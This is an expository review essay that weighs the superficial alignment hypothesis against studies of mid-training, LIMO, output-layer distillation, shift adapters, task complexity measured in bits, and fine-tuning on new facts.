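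Liu and colleagues found in *Midtraining Bridges* that adding FLAN barely changed the loss, but they measured loss on other datasets, while Kotha and Liang measured it on additional FLAN data. The models were also too small to do better than chance on ordinary benchmarks, so the experiment doesn't show that the best schedule would produce a better assistant.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), which used specialised text rather than instructions, largely ruled out the possibility that the early data helped only because the model saw them more often. A team at DatologyAI trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 200 billion tokens, either all general text or general text with a small share from a 300-million-token collection of chemistry, music notation or mathematical proofs. They then fine-tuned every model on the same collection until further passes stopped improving its loss on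 held-out text.

The models that were given the specialised text early finished with a lower loss, by 0.8 percent for chemistry, 1.5 percent for proofs and 2.0 percent for music. The difference for proofs was enough for a 1-billion-parameter model to beat a 3-billion-parameter model trained without early proofs. More fine-tuning couldn't close the gap because the models began to overfit after about five passes. When the same text made up 5 percent of a general mixture, a model could train on it 33 times and still overfit less in later fine-tuning than a model training on it for the first time.

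In NVIDIA experiments by Akter and colleagues, doubling the SFT data didn't make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. Together with the results above, this undermines the idea that "learned in pretraining" is only a label. But these findings give less support to the hypothesis itself, because if developers can decide how much is left for post-training to do, the superficiality of alignment depends on how they built the model and isn't a general feature of language models.

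### Claims about one base model

The hypothesis can also be false of a particular base model, so it isn't trivially true even if a developer could make it true of the next one. Similarly, if a school moves algebra from ninth grade to eighth, "pupils learn algebra before ninth grade" becomes true of that school, but it was false the year before and may still be false of other schools.

One can also measure what post-training adds to a finished base model. In IBM's PRISM study, for instance, reinforcement learning still raised Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics score by more than 20 points after mid-training, and a defender of the hypothesis would have to explain that gain as a change of format. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure of task complexity also applies to one set of weights at a time.

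The triviality argument does succeed against a looser use of the hypothesis. People may infer that conversations and demonstrations in general teach little because a recent base model needs little post-training. That inference fails if the developer trained the base model on millions of them.

Testing a claim about one base model still requires a way to decide whether an improvement is a gain in capability. This decision is hardest for long step-by-step reasoning.

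### Is long reasoning a format?

Long chain-of-thought reasoning looks like a format in some respects. It has a recognisable style, with frequent checks and words such as "wait", and a model can learn it from a small number of examples. But it also lets models solve problems they otherwise get wrong, which is what people usually mean by a capability.

An answer's format can affect whether it is correct because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. If the model has to answer 47 × 86 immediately, it must produce 4,042 without writing any intermediate results. If it first writes 3,760 (47 × 80) and 282 (47 × 6), it only has to add them. Writing these steps changes the format of the answer and is part of the reason the model gets it right. Bullet points and friendly greetings don't have this effect. So it may be more useful to ask what a model must already know for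 the format to help.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO* ("Less Is More for Reasoning"), extended the superficial alignment hypothesis in this direction. They propose that once a model has learned enough about a field in pretraining, it needs only a few careful demonstrations of how to use that knowledge for complex reasoning. They began with tens of millions of mathematics problems and removed those that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could solve in a few attempts. From the rest, they kept only problems that much stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, often failed, then balanced the set by topic, which left 817 problems. The solutions came from people and several models, and the researchers chose ones that explained the difficult steps and included checks of the work.

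The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples and, for comparison, on two much larger datasets. These figures come from the paper's original February 2025 version.

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% |

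The result is impressive, but Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is not a base model, because Alibaba had already post-trained it on undisclosed data. LIMO therefore shows that 817 examples were enough after Alibaba's pretraining and post-training, but can't show that pretraining alone supplied everything else the model needed. If Liu, Chen and colleagues are right that Qwen2.5's developers used question-answer pairs in pretraining, LIMO may be a real example of the last step in the thought experiment, where a small dataset is enough because the developer has already trained the model on a large one.

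Ye and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of pretraining by fine-tuning an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0 percent on AIME 2024 and 60.4 percent on MATH500. They attribute the 47-point gap on AIME to the newer model's better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. That is plausible, but the two models also had different post-training, and the comparison can't separate its effect from that of pretraining. It does show that the examples don't supply the whole ability, because the older model should then have scored much closer to the newer one.

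The form of the demonstrations also mattered. For 500 of the problems, Ye and colleagues sorted solutions into five levels by how well they were organised, how fully they explained each step and how often they checked it. Training on the best level instead of the worst added about 15 points on AIME and 12 on MATH500. Models trained on better solutions also wrote longer answers with more words such as "wait" and "perhaps". These results suggest that a model needs both the right way of working through a problem and enough prior knowledge to use it. It is reasonable to call the first of these "format", as long as one doesn't assume that format is superficial.

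### Doubts about the test problems

The AIME 2024 scores may overstate how much reasoning LIMO brought out. That competition took place months before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so its problems and solutions could have been in the training data. The 2025 competition took place after the release. In *Input-Time Scaling* (2025), what appears to be a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 61.0 percent on the 2024 problems but only 40.0 percent on the 2025 ones after fine-tuning on LIMO's data. When fine-tuned instead on data from OpenThoughts, which the study treats as lower-quality, it scored 63.7 and 50.0 percent.

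If the older problems had leaked, that would explain the 21-point drop. But each year's test has only 30 problems, so the drop is about six problems, and the 2025 problems may have been harder. The comparison is stronger evidence against LIMO's claim about careful selection, since training on the OpenThoughts data gave better scores in both years.

Ye and colleagues also tested their model on newer exams, partly to avoid this problem. On problems from a 2024 Chinese high-school competition, accuracy rose from 27.3 to 75.4 percent, although LIMO's training set contained no problems in Chinese. On a new set of elementary problems the researchers wrote, it rose from 56.7 to 76.2 percent. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the gains on all these tests.

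Contamination can also make the hypothesis trivially true if pretraining is defined only as whatever comes before post-training. If a base model has memorised the answers to a test and a few examples get it to recite them, it learned what it needed before post-training, so the hypothesis is true of its score. Li and colleagues cite an earlier report that some models seemed to have had GSM8K's training problems, or even its test problems, in their pretraining data without their developers mentioning it.

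### What a base model's score can show

All of these arguments need an estimate of what a model could do before post-training, and the obvious estimate is the base model's own score. Chan and colleagues argue that this score is unreliable because a base model may continue the text without answering the question. It has learned to produce likely text, and the correct answer is only sometimes the most likely text. Given a multiple-choice question, it might continue with "C" and then explain why C is a common mistake. An automatic grader would process only the "C" and count it as a failure of reasoning.

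They illustrated the problem with 13 base models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with up to 32 billion parameters. At least some of these had been through mid-training, which Chan and colleagues count as part of pretraining. Each prompt said that if one person did something, another did something else. In 7,600 prompts, the next sentence confirmed the first event, so the model could validly conclude that the second had happened. In another 7,600, it confirmed the second event, which doesn't establish whether the first had happened.

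Most of the models completed most prompts of both kinds by repeating whichever event the second sentence had left out. This gives a valid conclusion for one kind of prompt and a fallacy for the other. Chan and colleagues explain this as copying, in which a model picks the name that has appeared only once and then repeats the words that followed it.

The experiment is good evidence that a base model can reach a correct conclusion without reasoning. It is weaker evidence that wrong answers don't reveal a lack of ability, because a model that couldn't tell the two arguments apart would behave the same way. Running the same prompts on tuned versions of these models would have helped distinguish the two explanations, but the experiment includes only base models.

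This problem weakens evidence both for and against the superficial alignment hypothesis. A low base score followed by a high score after SFT doesn't prove that SFT taught a skill, since the model may only have begun attempting the task. A high base score doesn't prove that the model had learned to reason, either. Chan and colleagues accept that base scores are useful to developers because they often predict performance after post-training, but they object to treating the difference between base and post-trained scores as a measure of how much reasoning has improved.

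Mid-training complicates the comparison because it can change how often a base model tries to answer, as well as how well it answers. More frequent attempts may account for some of the 16 points that Li and colleagues' model gained on GSM8K. Fine-tuning the versions of their model with and without instruction data on the same 1,000 examples would test this, since so few examples would teach little besides the habit of answering. If the version without instruction data caught up, the instruction data had mostly taught a format, but if a large gap remained, it had probably taught something more. Both versions are public, so the experiment would take little compute.

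## Superficial: how small a change to a model has to be

A base model's score depends partly on whether it attempts the task, so the score can't show how much post-training added. Another approach is to measure how large a change the model needs to score well. If a very small change is enough, the model presumably had most of what it needed already. A "small" change could be one that affects only one part of the model, or one that takes few bits to write down.

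### Changing only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, call knowledge superficial if a model can gain it by restyling its tokens, with no change in how it relates the tokens of a text to each other. To make this measurable, they use the structure of the model. Most of its layers turn the text so far, *x*, into a list of numbers *f*(*x*). The output layer, a matrix *W*, then converts those numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues froze *f* and trained only a correction to *W*:

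scores = (*W* + Δ*W*) *f*(*x*)

The correction can make the model begin with "To find" instead of a heading, but it can't change what the earlier layers computed from the text.

They trained the correction by distillation, teaching the base model to match the chat model's next-token probabilities on the same text. They chose this over ordinary fine-tuning because outside data might have added facts the chat model lacked. The experiment used Llama-2, whose base models had seen an unknown amount of instruction data.

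| Model | GSM8K correct | Toxicity score (Toxigen) | Harmful answers (AdvBench) | True and informative (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.7% | 0.77 | 66% | 34% |
| with URIAL's prompt | 4.9% | 0.00 | 7% | 41% |
| with LIMA's method | 5.8% | 0.86 | 84% | 42% |
| with new output layer | 14.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 66% |
| official chat version | 23.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 68% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.6% | 0.85 | 80% | 23% |
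| with new output layer | 22.6% | 0.00 | 0% | 55% |
| official chat version | 32.4% | 0.00 | 0% | 71% |

The new output layer matched the chat models on toxicity and safety. Across the two sizes, it recovered 58 percent of their gain on GSM8K and 78 percent on TruthfulQA. It also did better than URIAL and LIMA, but it had the advantage of roughly 3,100 training questions from the same four benchmarks. It recovered less of the GSM8K gain for two other models, about a quarter for Mistral-7B-v0.3 and 38 percent for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

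Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely superficial but also involves reasoning and integrating context. They illustrate the remaining gap with a problem about buying 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it correctly worked out $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The chat model wrote the same three amounts and got the right total, $694.

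This example also shows that "restyling", a change that is superficial by this definition, can improve reasoning. The base model's worse mistake was to ignore the quantities, and the new output layer fixed it by getting the model to write out its steps.

The safety results are clearer. In a variant of the method, the correction takes the base model's highest token scores as input, so it can be used on another model with the same vocabulary. A correction learned from the 7B models cut the 13B base model's rate of harmful answers from 80 percent to zero. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat until it gave harmful answers to 96 percent of AdvBench's requests. Adding the correction to this model reduced the rate to 8 percent and lowered its MMLU score by only one point.

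### A smaller change in more places

A change to the output layer is shallow but not small, since that layer has about 131 million weights in Llama-2-7B (4,096 for each of 32,000 tokens). If changing this layer doesn't produce a skill, a much smaller change elsewhere in the model still might.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, added a list of numbers to the output of each layer. The numbers in this "shift adapter" are the same for every input, so any difference between the model's answers to two questions has to come from the frozen model. They compared it with LoRA, a common method that trains a small correction to each weight matrix. Over 18 models and 17 tasks, mostly classification and multiple-choice questions, average accuracy was 62.0 percent without adaptation, 74.6 percent with the shift adapter and 74.5 percent with LoRA. For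 Qwen2.5-1.5B, the shift adapter had about 40,000 trainable numbers and LoRA had 9.2 million.

They conclude that a model already contains the expertise and that adaptation only activates it. However, 14 of the 18 models were instruction-tuned, so in most cases some of that expertise may have come from post-training.

Gröger and colleagues also show that a small change can teach a model something new. A shift adapter could memorise about 200 entries of an arbitrary lookup table, which no model could have learned in pretraining. To tell whether an adapter was storing new information or activating what the model had already learned, they tested it on cases it hadn't seen. After training on eight examples of a behaviour such as answering in French, the adapter achieved 59 percent of the gain it got from 80 examples, measured on new questions. After training on eight entries from a table with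 26 keys, it answered 28 percent of questions about those eight keys and almost none about the other 18.

### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues set aside where a change is made and measure its length. In their framework, a task T consists of possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a rule for scoring outputs. In GSM8K, for example, the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. A program's score on T is its average score over the distribution of inputs. Task complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program P that scores at least δ:

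C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }

This extends Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, to tasks that have many inputs and allow some errors.

A program that solved 90 percent of GSM8K problems from scratch would need to process English, plan a solution and do arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. It could be much shorter if it could use a language model. Let θ be the model's weights and P_θ a program that can read them at no cost:

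C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task at that level of performance:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

Suppose the shortest program that solves 70 percent of the problems is a billion bits long without the model and 5,000 bits long with it. The model then contains 999,995,000 bits of information about solving 70 percent of the problems.

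Vergara-Browne and colleagues call a model (*b*, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ *b*, meaning that a program of at most *b* bits gets the model to a score of δ. They restate the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that a pretrained model is (*b*, δ)-adaptable, with a small *b* and a high δ, to many useful tasks with high C(T_δ). They found no principled way to decide what counts as small or high, so they plot the best score found at each program length.

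This version answers one of the objections by Raghavendra and colleagues, who showed that performance often keeps rising with more fine-tuning data. A model might need 5,000 bits to solve 70 percent of problems and many millions to solve 80 percent. The hypothesis can then be true at 70 percent and false at 80 percent.

But the new version also drops the word "format". A short program can supply a new fact as easily as a format.

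### How examples, weights and prompts become programs

In the experiments, a program is a Python script plus any files it loads. Standard Python libraries are free, and so are the model's weights. This puts the three usual arguments for the hypothesis on one scale:

- If a prompt is enough, the program contains the prompt and places it before each question.
- If a few training examples are enough, the program contains those examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering.
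- If changing a few parameters is enough, the program contains the new parameters, normally at 16 bits each.

Arithmetic coding compresses the prompts and training examples, using the language model's own probabilities. A token to which the model gives probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with probability one half takes one bit and a token with probability one in a thousand takes about ten. In a worked solution, the "10" after "6 + 4 =" takes almost no bits because the model gives it a very high probability. The program has the same model, so it can reverse the compression. When it fine-tunes on examples, it decompresses one batch and trains on it before decompressing the next.

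Only the finished program counts towards the length, not the work of finding it. The researchers can train an adapter on all 395,000 examples in their mathematics dataset and count only the adapter's weights and the script.

### What short programs achieved

The main experiments started from the stage-1 checkpoints of SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B. Without adaptation, these models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, or about a hundred words of plain English) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 percent. Much of that program is probably code. The shortest programs usually used a prompting method, and the script for those methods takes 3,704 bits. If this program used one too, its compressed prompt was only 654 bits long.

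Raising the score another six points, to 78.4 percent, took a program 275 times longer, at about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes). A similarly short program, of 3,992 bits, improved Olmo 3 7B's translation from English to French, raising its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. In general, prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, small training sets among those of middle length, and stored parameters among the longest.

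Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared the stage-1 checkpoints with randomly initialised models and with the final post-trained ones. No program they tried got a randomly initialised Olmo 3 7B above 1.1 percent on GSM8K, whereas the stage-1 checkpoint reached 67.6 percent with a program of about 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow rules such as using no commas, the stage-1 checkpoint reached at most 68.5 percent, with a program of 25 million bits. The randomly initialised model reached 26.6 percent, presumably because even nonsense can satisfy some of the rules.

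For the post-trained models, program length made little difference beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes). Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe this as a collapse in complexity. In their view, pretraining makes a high score possible, though sometimes only with a long program, and post-training makes it easy to reach. They also write, in a summary for the ICML conference, that their results support the intuition that post-training adds little new information.

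SmolLM3 fits that intuition less well. None of the programs tested got its stage-1 checkpoint above 58.4 percent on GSM8K, while the final model reached 82.8 percent. The gap on IFEval was also large, at 49.6 against 70.5 percent. Some part of the training after stage 1 added either information or a way of using it that none of these programs supplied.

### The objection to the output-layer test

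Vergara-Browne and colleagues also applied Chen and colleagues' approach, which trains only the output layer, to Olmo 3 7B. The resulting programs were neither short nor accurate on GSM8K or the other tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only if a linear layer can extract it. Researchers who study models' internal representations have similarly debated whether a simple classifier is the right test of what a representation contains.

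The objection holds against using the output layer as a general test of whether a model already had a skill. Llama-2 fails Chen and colleagues' test on GSM8K, yet a few hundred bytes are enough to bring out much of the same skill in Olmo 3 32B. These are very different models, but there is more direct evidence from Olmo 3 7B, on which short programs did better than a new output layer. Chen and colleagues still answer the narrower question of how much of the chat model's behaviour depends on the final choice of tokens.

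### How tight the estimates are

No algorithm can calculate task complexity for every task, so all the measured lengths are upper bounds. Finding a 4,358-bit program proves that the shortest one is no longer than that, but a much shorter one may exist.

In at least one case the bound is clearly loose. The program that achieves SmolLM3's best stage-1 score on GSM8K is 50 billion bits long, or about 6 gigabytes. The model's 3 billion weights take up about the same space at 16 bits each, so the program must contain essentially a complete replacement for the model. It could ignore the original weights, so its length is no evidence that pretraining helped. A program could instead carry the GSM8K training data, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues put at about 30 million bits, and repeat the training in less than a thousandth of the space.

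Adapters may also take fewer bits to describe than their nominal size. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), adapters trained to memorise random text on Qwen2.5-1.5B stored about 2 bits per parameter, while Vergara-Browne and colleagues count 16 for LoRA. The 2 bits are a lower bound on capacity, so the saving might be smaller than eightfold. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested ordinary zip compression on the full models and saved about 20 percent. They also cite work in which a model learned to reason with only 13 trained parameters.

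C(T_δ), the other half of the definition, is even harder to estimate, because measuring it would require finding the shortest program that solves grade-school mathematics without any pretrained model. The experiments therefore can't determine I(T_δ; θ), the information in the model, and the claim that these tasks are complex without a model remains an assumption, though a very plausible one.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that is easier to compute. They record the loss on each training example just before the model learns from it, then subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples:

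EDL = Σᵢ (loss on example *i* before training on it − final loss on new examples)

If the losses on four examples are 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits, and the final loss on new examples is 2 bits, the excess description length (EDL) is 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4 bits. Encoding the four answers took 12 bits, and the other 8 are detail that the finished model still couldn't predict in a new example. A program that contains training examples has to encode such detail too, so its length can overstate how much the model learned. With random labels, EDL is close to zero because the model can't learn anything that would help with new examples.

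Donoway and colleagues designed EDL to help separate eliciting a capability from teaching one. They also show that learning a format produces a brief effect early in training that is distinct from acquiring a capability. That could address the problem that a short program may contain either, but the paper offers only proofs and toy models, with no figures for real base models.

### The missing mid-trained checkpoint

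The "pretrained" models in this comparison are stage-1 checkpoints, while the "post-trained" models have been through mid-training, long-context training and post-training. For SmolLM3, those middle phases used far more tokens than post-training did, and they included instructions and worked reasoning. Runwal and colleagues cite Olmo 3's mid-training as an example of a phase meant to build reasoning before fine-tuning. The drop from 5 million bits to about 10,000 therefore reflects all the training after stage 1, and the experiment can't show how much of it came from post-training.

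The choice of tests adds to the problem. Both developers' post-training data included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. They also ran the comparison on translation and a test of whether one sentence implies another, but they plot those results without discussing them.

This overlap brings back the triviality argument in terms of bits. If a developer trains the model on worked solutions that a program would otherwise have to contain, C(T_δ | θ) falls because the information is now in the weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove a matching inequality, in which K(θ) is the length of the shortest description of the model:

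C(T_δ) ≤ C(T_δ | θ) + K(θ) + a constant

If a task is complex and the program is short, the rest of the information needed for the task must come from the model, but we can't tell from the inequality in which training phase the model acquired it.

The same search still needs to be run on the mid-trained base model. All three checkpoints would need the same target score, one that each can reach, such as 65 percent on GSM8K for Olmo 3 7B, because their best scores differ. Suppose the shortest programs found were 5 million bits at stage 1, 50,000 after mid-training and 5,000 after post-training. Mid-training would then account for 99 percent of the reduction in bits, or two of the three tenfold reductions if measured by ratio. By either measure, post-training would be superficial for this base model mainly because of mid-training. If the middle figure were 4 million instead, most of the reduction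 would come from post-training.

The result would be easier to interpret if the experiment included a copy of the stage-1 checkpoint trained on the same amount of general text, which would separate the effect of instructions and worked solutions from the effect of more training. Including a task whose training data appear in neither phase would also help. Even then, the comparison would be between upper bounds, and a search that happened to work better on assistant-like models would exaggerate the drop.

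### The nearest existing measurements

No published study appears to have measured task complexity on a stage-1 checkpoint, the mid-trained base model made from it and the final model. Gröger and colleagues come closest, with 15 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. This model's mid-training, which followed stage 1, used 50 billion tokens from a mixture that included FLAN instructions and mathematics problems. At each checkpoint, they trained shift adapters of the same size on their 17 tasks. At fewer checkpoints, they also measured how precisely an adapter had to be set to produce ten behaviours. They varied the adapter within a plane and recorded the share of the plane where it kept at least half its peak effect.

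| OLMo-2-7B checkpoint | Accuracy without adapter | Accuracy with adapter | Share of settings that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of stage 1 | 56% | 72% | 0.17 |
| Released base model | 62% | 74% | 0.40 |
| After SFT | 63% | 73% | 0.78 |
| Final instruct model | 63% | 73% | 0.79 |

Without an adapter, accuracy rose by seven points, six of them from mid-training. With an adapter, accuracy hardly changed after stage 1, which suggests that the later phases mostly made existing abilities easier to use on these tasks. In the last column, mid-training accounts for a smaller share of the gain, at 37 percent of the increase in area, or 56 percent on a logarithmic scale, which is closer to counting bits. That column covers behaviours such as answering in a given style, so it may be a poor guide to mathematics.

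Other studies give mixed results. *How2Everything* (2026), which tests how well models write step-by-step procedures, gives OLMo-2 1B a score of 1.59 at the end of stage 1, 6.39 after mid-training and 5.96 after post-training. The whole gain came from mid-training, though all three scores are low. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tests probes on Olmo 3 7B, one of the models Vergara-Browne and colleagues used. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal activations. With a million training labels, the probes' error fell from 0.151 at the end of stage 1 to 0.105 after mid-training, and was 0.111 in the released base model. Post-training further lowered the error on truth, regardless of the number of labels.

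In IBM's PRISM study, reinforcement learning barely changed the models' internal representations after mid-training, with a similarity above 0.998, where 1 means identical. Mid-training also changed far more of the weights than reinforcement learning did. But neither result measures the amount of information in a change, since a program can contain a small dataset and use it to change every weight.

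*No Second Run* (2026) fine-tunes different base models on the same data and compares how much of it each needs to reach a given score. Adapting this method to compare a stage-1 checkpoint with its mid-trained successor could fill the gap by showing how many post-training examples mid-training replaces. The paper leaves comparisons between checkpoints from a single training run to future work.

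## Knowledge and skill: what supervised fine-tuning adds beyond style

A few hundred bytes can encode a fact, a method or a style of answering, so the size of a change to a model isn't enough to determine what the change contains. To tell these apart, researchers have fine-tuned base models on increasing amounts of data and recorded which errors disappear, or have checked which facts a base model knew and then fine-tuned it on facts it didn't know.

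### Scores that keep rising

Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on one task at a time, with up to 15,000 examples. They avoided instruct models because developers had probably trained those on similar tasks. The four kinds of task were grade-school mathematics, questions that take two steps to answer, coding, and following instructions with explicit constraints. The test prompts contained no solved examples.

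Scores grew roughly as a power law in the number of examples:

*P* = *aD*^(1/*b*)

Here *P* is the score in percent, *D* is the number of examples, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, *a* is 19.47 and *b* is 7.66. With 1,000 examples, *D*^(1/*b*) is about 2.46, so the formula gives 48.0 percent, close to the measured 46.5. The formula gives 35.5 percent for 100 examples and 62.4 percent for the full 7,500. Each tenfold increase in examples multiplies the score by 10^(1/7.66), or about 1.35. The table shows this relative gain for each of the smaller models, calculated from the fitted constants.

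| Training data | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35% | 59% | 52% |
| Two-step questions | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Coding | 10% | 14% | 38% |
| Instructions similar to the test (Conifer) | 21% | 28% | 26% |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 12% | 16% | 17% |

The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it predicts that Llama-3-8B would score 100 percent on GSM8K after about 280,000 examples. It also fits some tasks only loosely. For two-step questions, it gives 28 percent at 1,000 examples, while the paper elsewhere reports 36 percent, though the test had only 100 questions. But the steady growth seems real, because Raghavendra and colleagues found a similar trend on GSM1k, a private test written to catch models that had seen GSM8K's problems.

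The same curves show how much the results depend on the base model. Models that started ahead stayed ahead as the data grew. In a separate fit, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 reached about 47 percent with 1,000 mathematics examples, and the 70-billion-parameter version reached about 69 percent.

Llama-3 8B solved only 14.7 percent of GSM8K problems after training on LIMA's data, yet GPT-4o usually preferred its answers to those of the model trained on mathematics. On the two-step questions, the LIMA-trained model was again less accurate, at 21 percent against 36, but this time the judge preferred the more accurate model's answers, by 57 percent to 20. Preference scores can therefore be higher for the more accurate model on one task and for the less accurate model on another, which makes LIMA's chat results a poor guide to skill.

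The 14.7 percent score shows that learning to answer like an assistant doesn't by itself bring out a model's mathematical ability. But the mathematics examples didn't necessarily teach the missing skill. The study didn't test an untuned model with a few solved problems in its prompt, and a very short program was enough to bring Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 percent on the same test.

### Format errors and reasoning errors

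To find out what the extra examples improved, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o label the errors in wrong answers from Llama-3 models trained on none, 100, 1,000 or all of the examples. The labels were format error and reasoning error, plus arithmetic error in mathematics, and an answer could have more than one. The correct format in mathematics was a series of sub-questions with answers, followed by a marker and the final result.

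Format errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. The researchers also report that the total number of mistakes correlates more closely with reasoning errors (*r*² of 0.98 in mathematics) than with format errors (0.93). This adds little, because GPT-4o labelled only wrong answers and most wrong answers contain a faulty step, so reasoning errors were almost bound to fall along with the total.

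Formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, but accuracy kept rising. This is better evidence that fine-tuning taught more than format, since otherwise accuracy should have levelled off too. The later gains could come from new reasoning skill or from more reliable use of skill the model already had, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both.

### Whether the hypothesis promises saturation

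Nathan Lambert made a related criticism in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a 2025 post in his newsletter *Interconnects*. He thinks the LIMA paper leaves casual readers with the wrong lesson. He agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat tests, but says those gains don't always carry over to harder skills, and that other data can have effects that are "far from superficial".

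Lambert nonetheless believes that post-training mostly brings out what a base model already contains, and he calls the superficial alignment hypothesis another name for this view. He compares post-training to Formula 1, where a team starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then gains more from months of aerodynamic work than it usually does from changing the chassis. But he disagrees that bringing abilities out is a small job. He estimates that developers can do excellent instruction tuning with about a million prompts. That is far fewer than the 14.3 million in one large mathematics dataset, but a thousand times as many as LIMA used.

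One of Lambert's examples is OLMoE Instruct, whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between versions while most of its pretraining stayed the same. However, he counts mid-training as part of post-training, so some of that gain may have come from a better base model. He accepts Raghavendra and colleagues' conclusion that post-training can teach new skills, but adds that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new and often safer to assume that it appeared in the pretraining data.

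Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to both critics by arguing that the hypothesis requires only that a model reach high performance from little information, not that its performance saturate. The word "sufficiently" in LIMA's corollary supports their reading.

The critics' reading has more basis in the hypothesis. If alignment teaches only a format, and a model has learned the format after 100 examples, it should learn almost nothing from further examples. Llama-3-8B's rise from about 36 to 62 percent in mathematics counts against that, unless "format" includes how a model works through a problem. Vergara-Browne and colleagues avoid this difficulty by leaving format out of their definition, so their reply defends the claim about small datasets but not the claim that post-training teaches only format.

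### Teaching a model recent news

Facts are easier to study than skills, because researchers can choose ones that are unlikely to be in a model's training data. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended. For each event, they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is. They tested the base model and a copy first fine-tuned on older two-step questions, giving each the new facts either through fine-tuning or in the prompt.

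| Model | New facts | Direct questions correct | Two-step questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 8 | 12 |
| Trained on two-step questions | None | 32 | 27 |
| Base | By fine-tuning | 65 | 37 |
| Trained on two-step questions | By fine-tuning | 81 | 55 |
| Base | In the prompt | 49 | 34 |
| Trained on two-step questions | In the prompt | 86 | 71 |

Fine-tuning clearly added facts. The direct questions are an easy test because they were also the training prompts, but the base model also improved on the two-step questions, from 12 to 37. This refutes the version of the hypothesis that Raghavendra and colleagues tested, in which a model learns its knowledge "entirely" in pretraining. It hardly affects Zhou and colleagues' version, which says "almost entirely", because 100 events add very little to what a model learns from trillions of tokens.

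Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that training on reasoning helps a model absorb new facts. The results with facts in the prompt support this, but the fine-tuning results don't. On two-step questions, the reasoning-trained model was already 15 points ahead before either model had seen the news, and it was 18 points ahead afterwards. Even before seeing the news, training on old questions raised the score on direct questions about recent events from 8 to 32, so the base model must have known or been able to guess some answers that it didn't give.

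### When the new facts displace old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues examined how learning new facts affects the facts a model already knows in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They used the base version of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and database-generated questions about people, places and works. To test what the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of solved examples, each time taking its most probable answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, and as highly known if the most probable answer was right every time. About 36 percent of the facts were unknown.

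They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions outside the training data. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. When its accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes over the data, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy had fallen. A linear formula describes the pattern well:

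accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

If half the facts in the training set are known to the model and half are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half would score about 40.6 percent. Once it has also learned the unknown half, it would score 36.4 percent, slightly less than at the start. When the researchers trained on unknown facts alone, accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6 percent at the best stopping point to 55.8 percent at the end.

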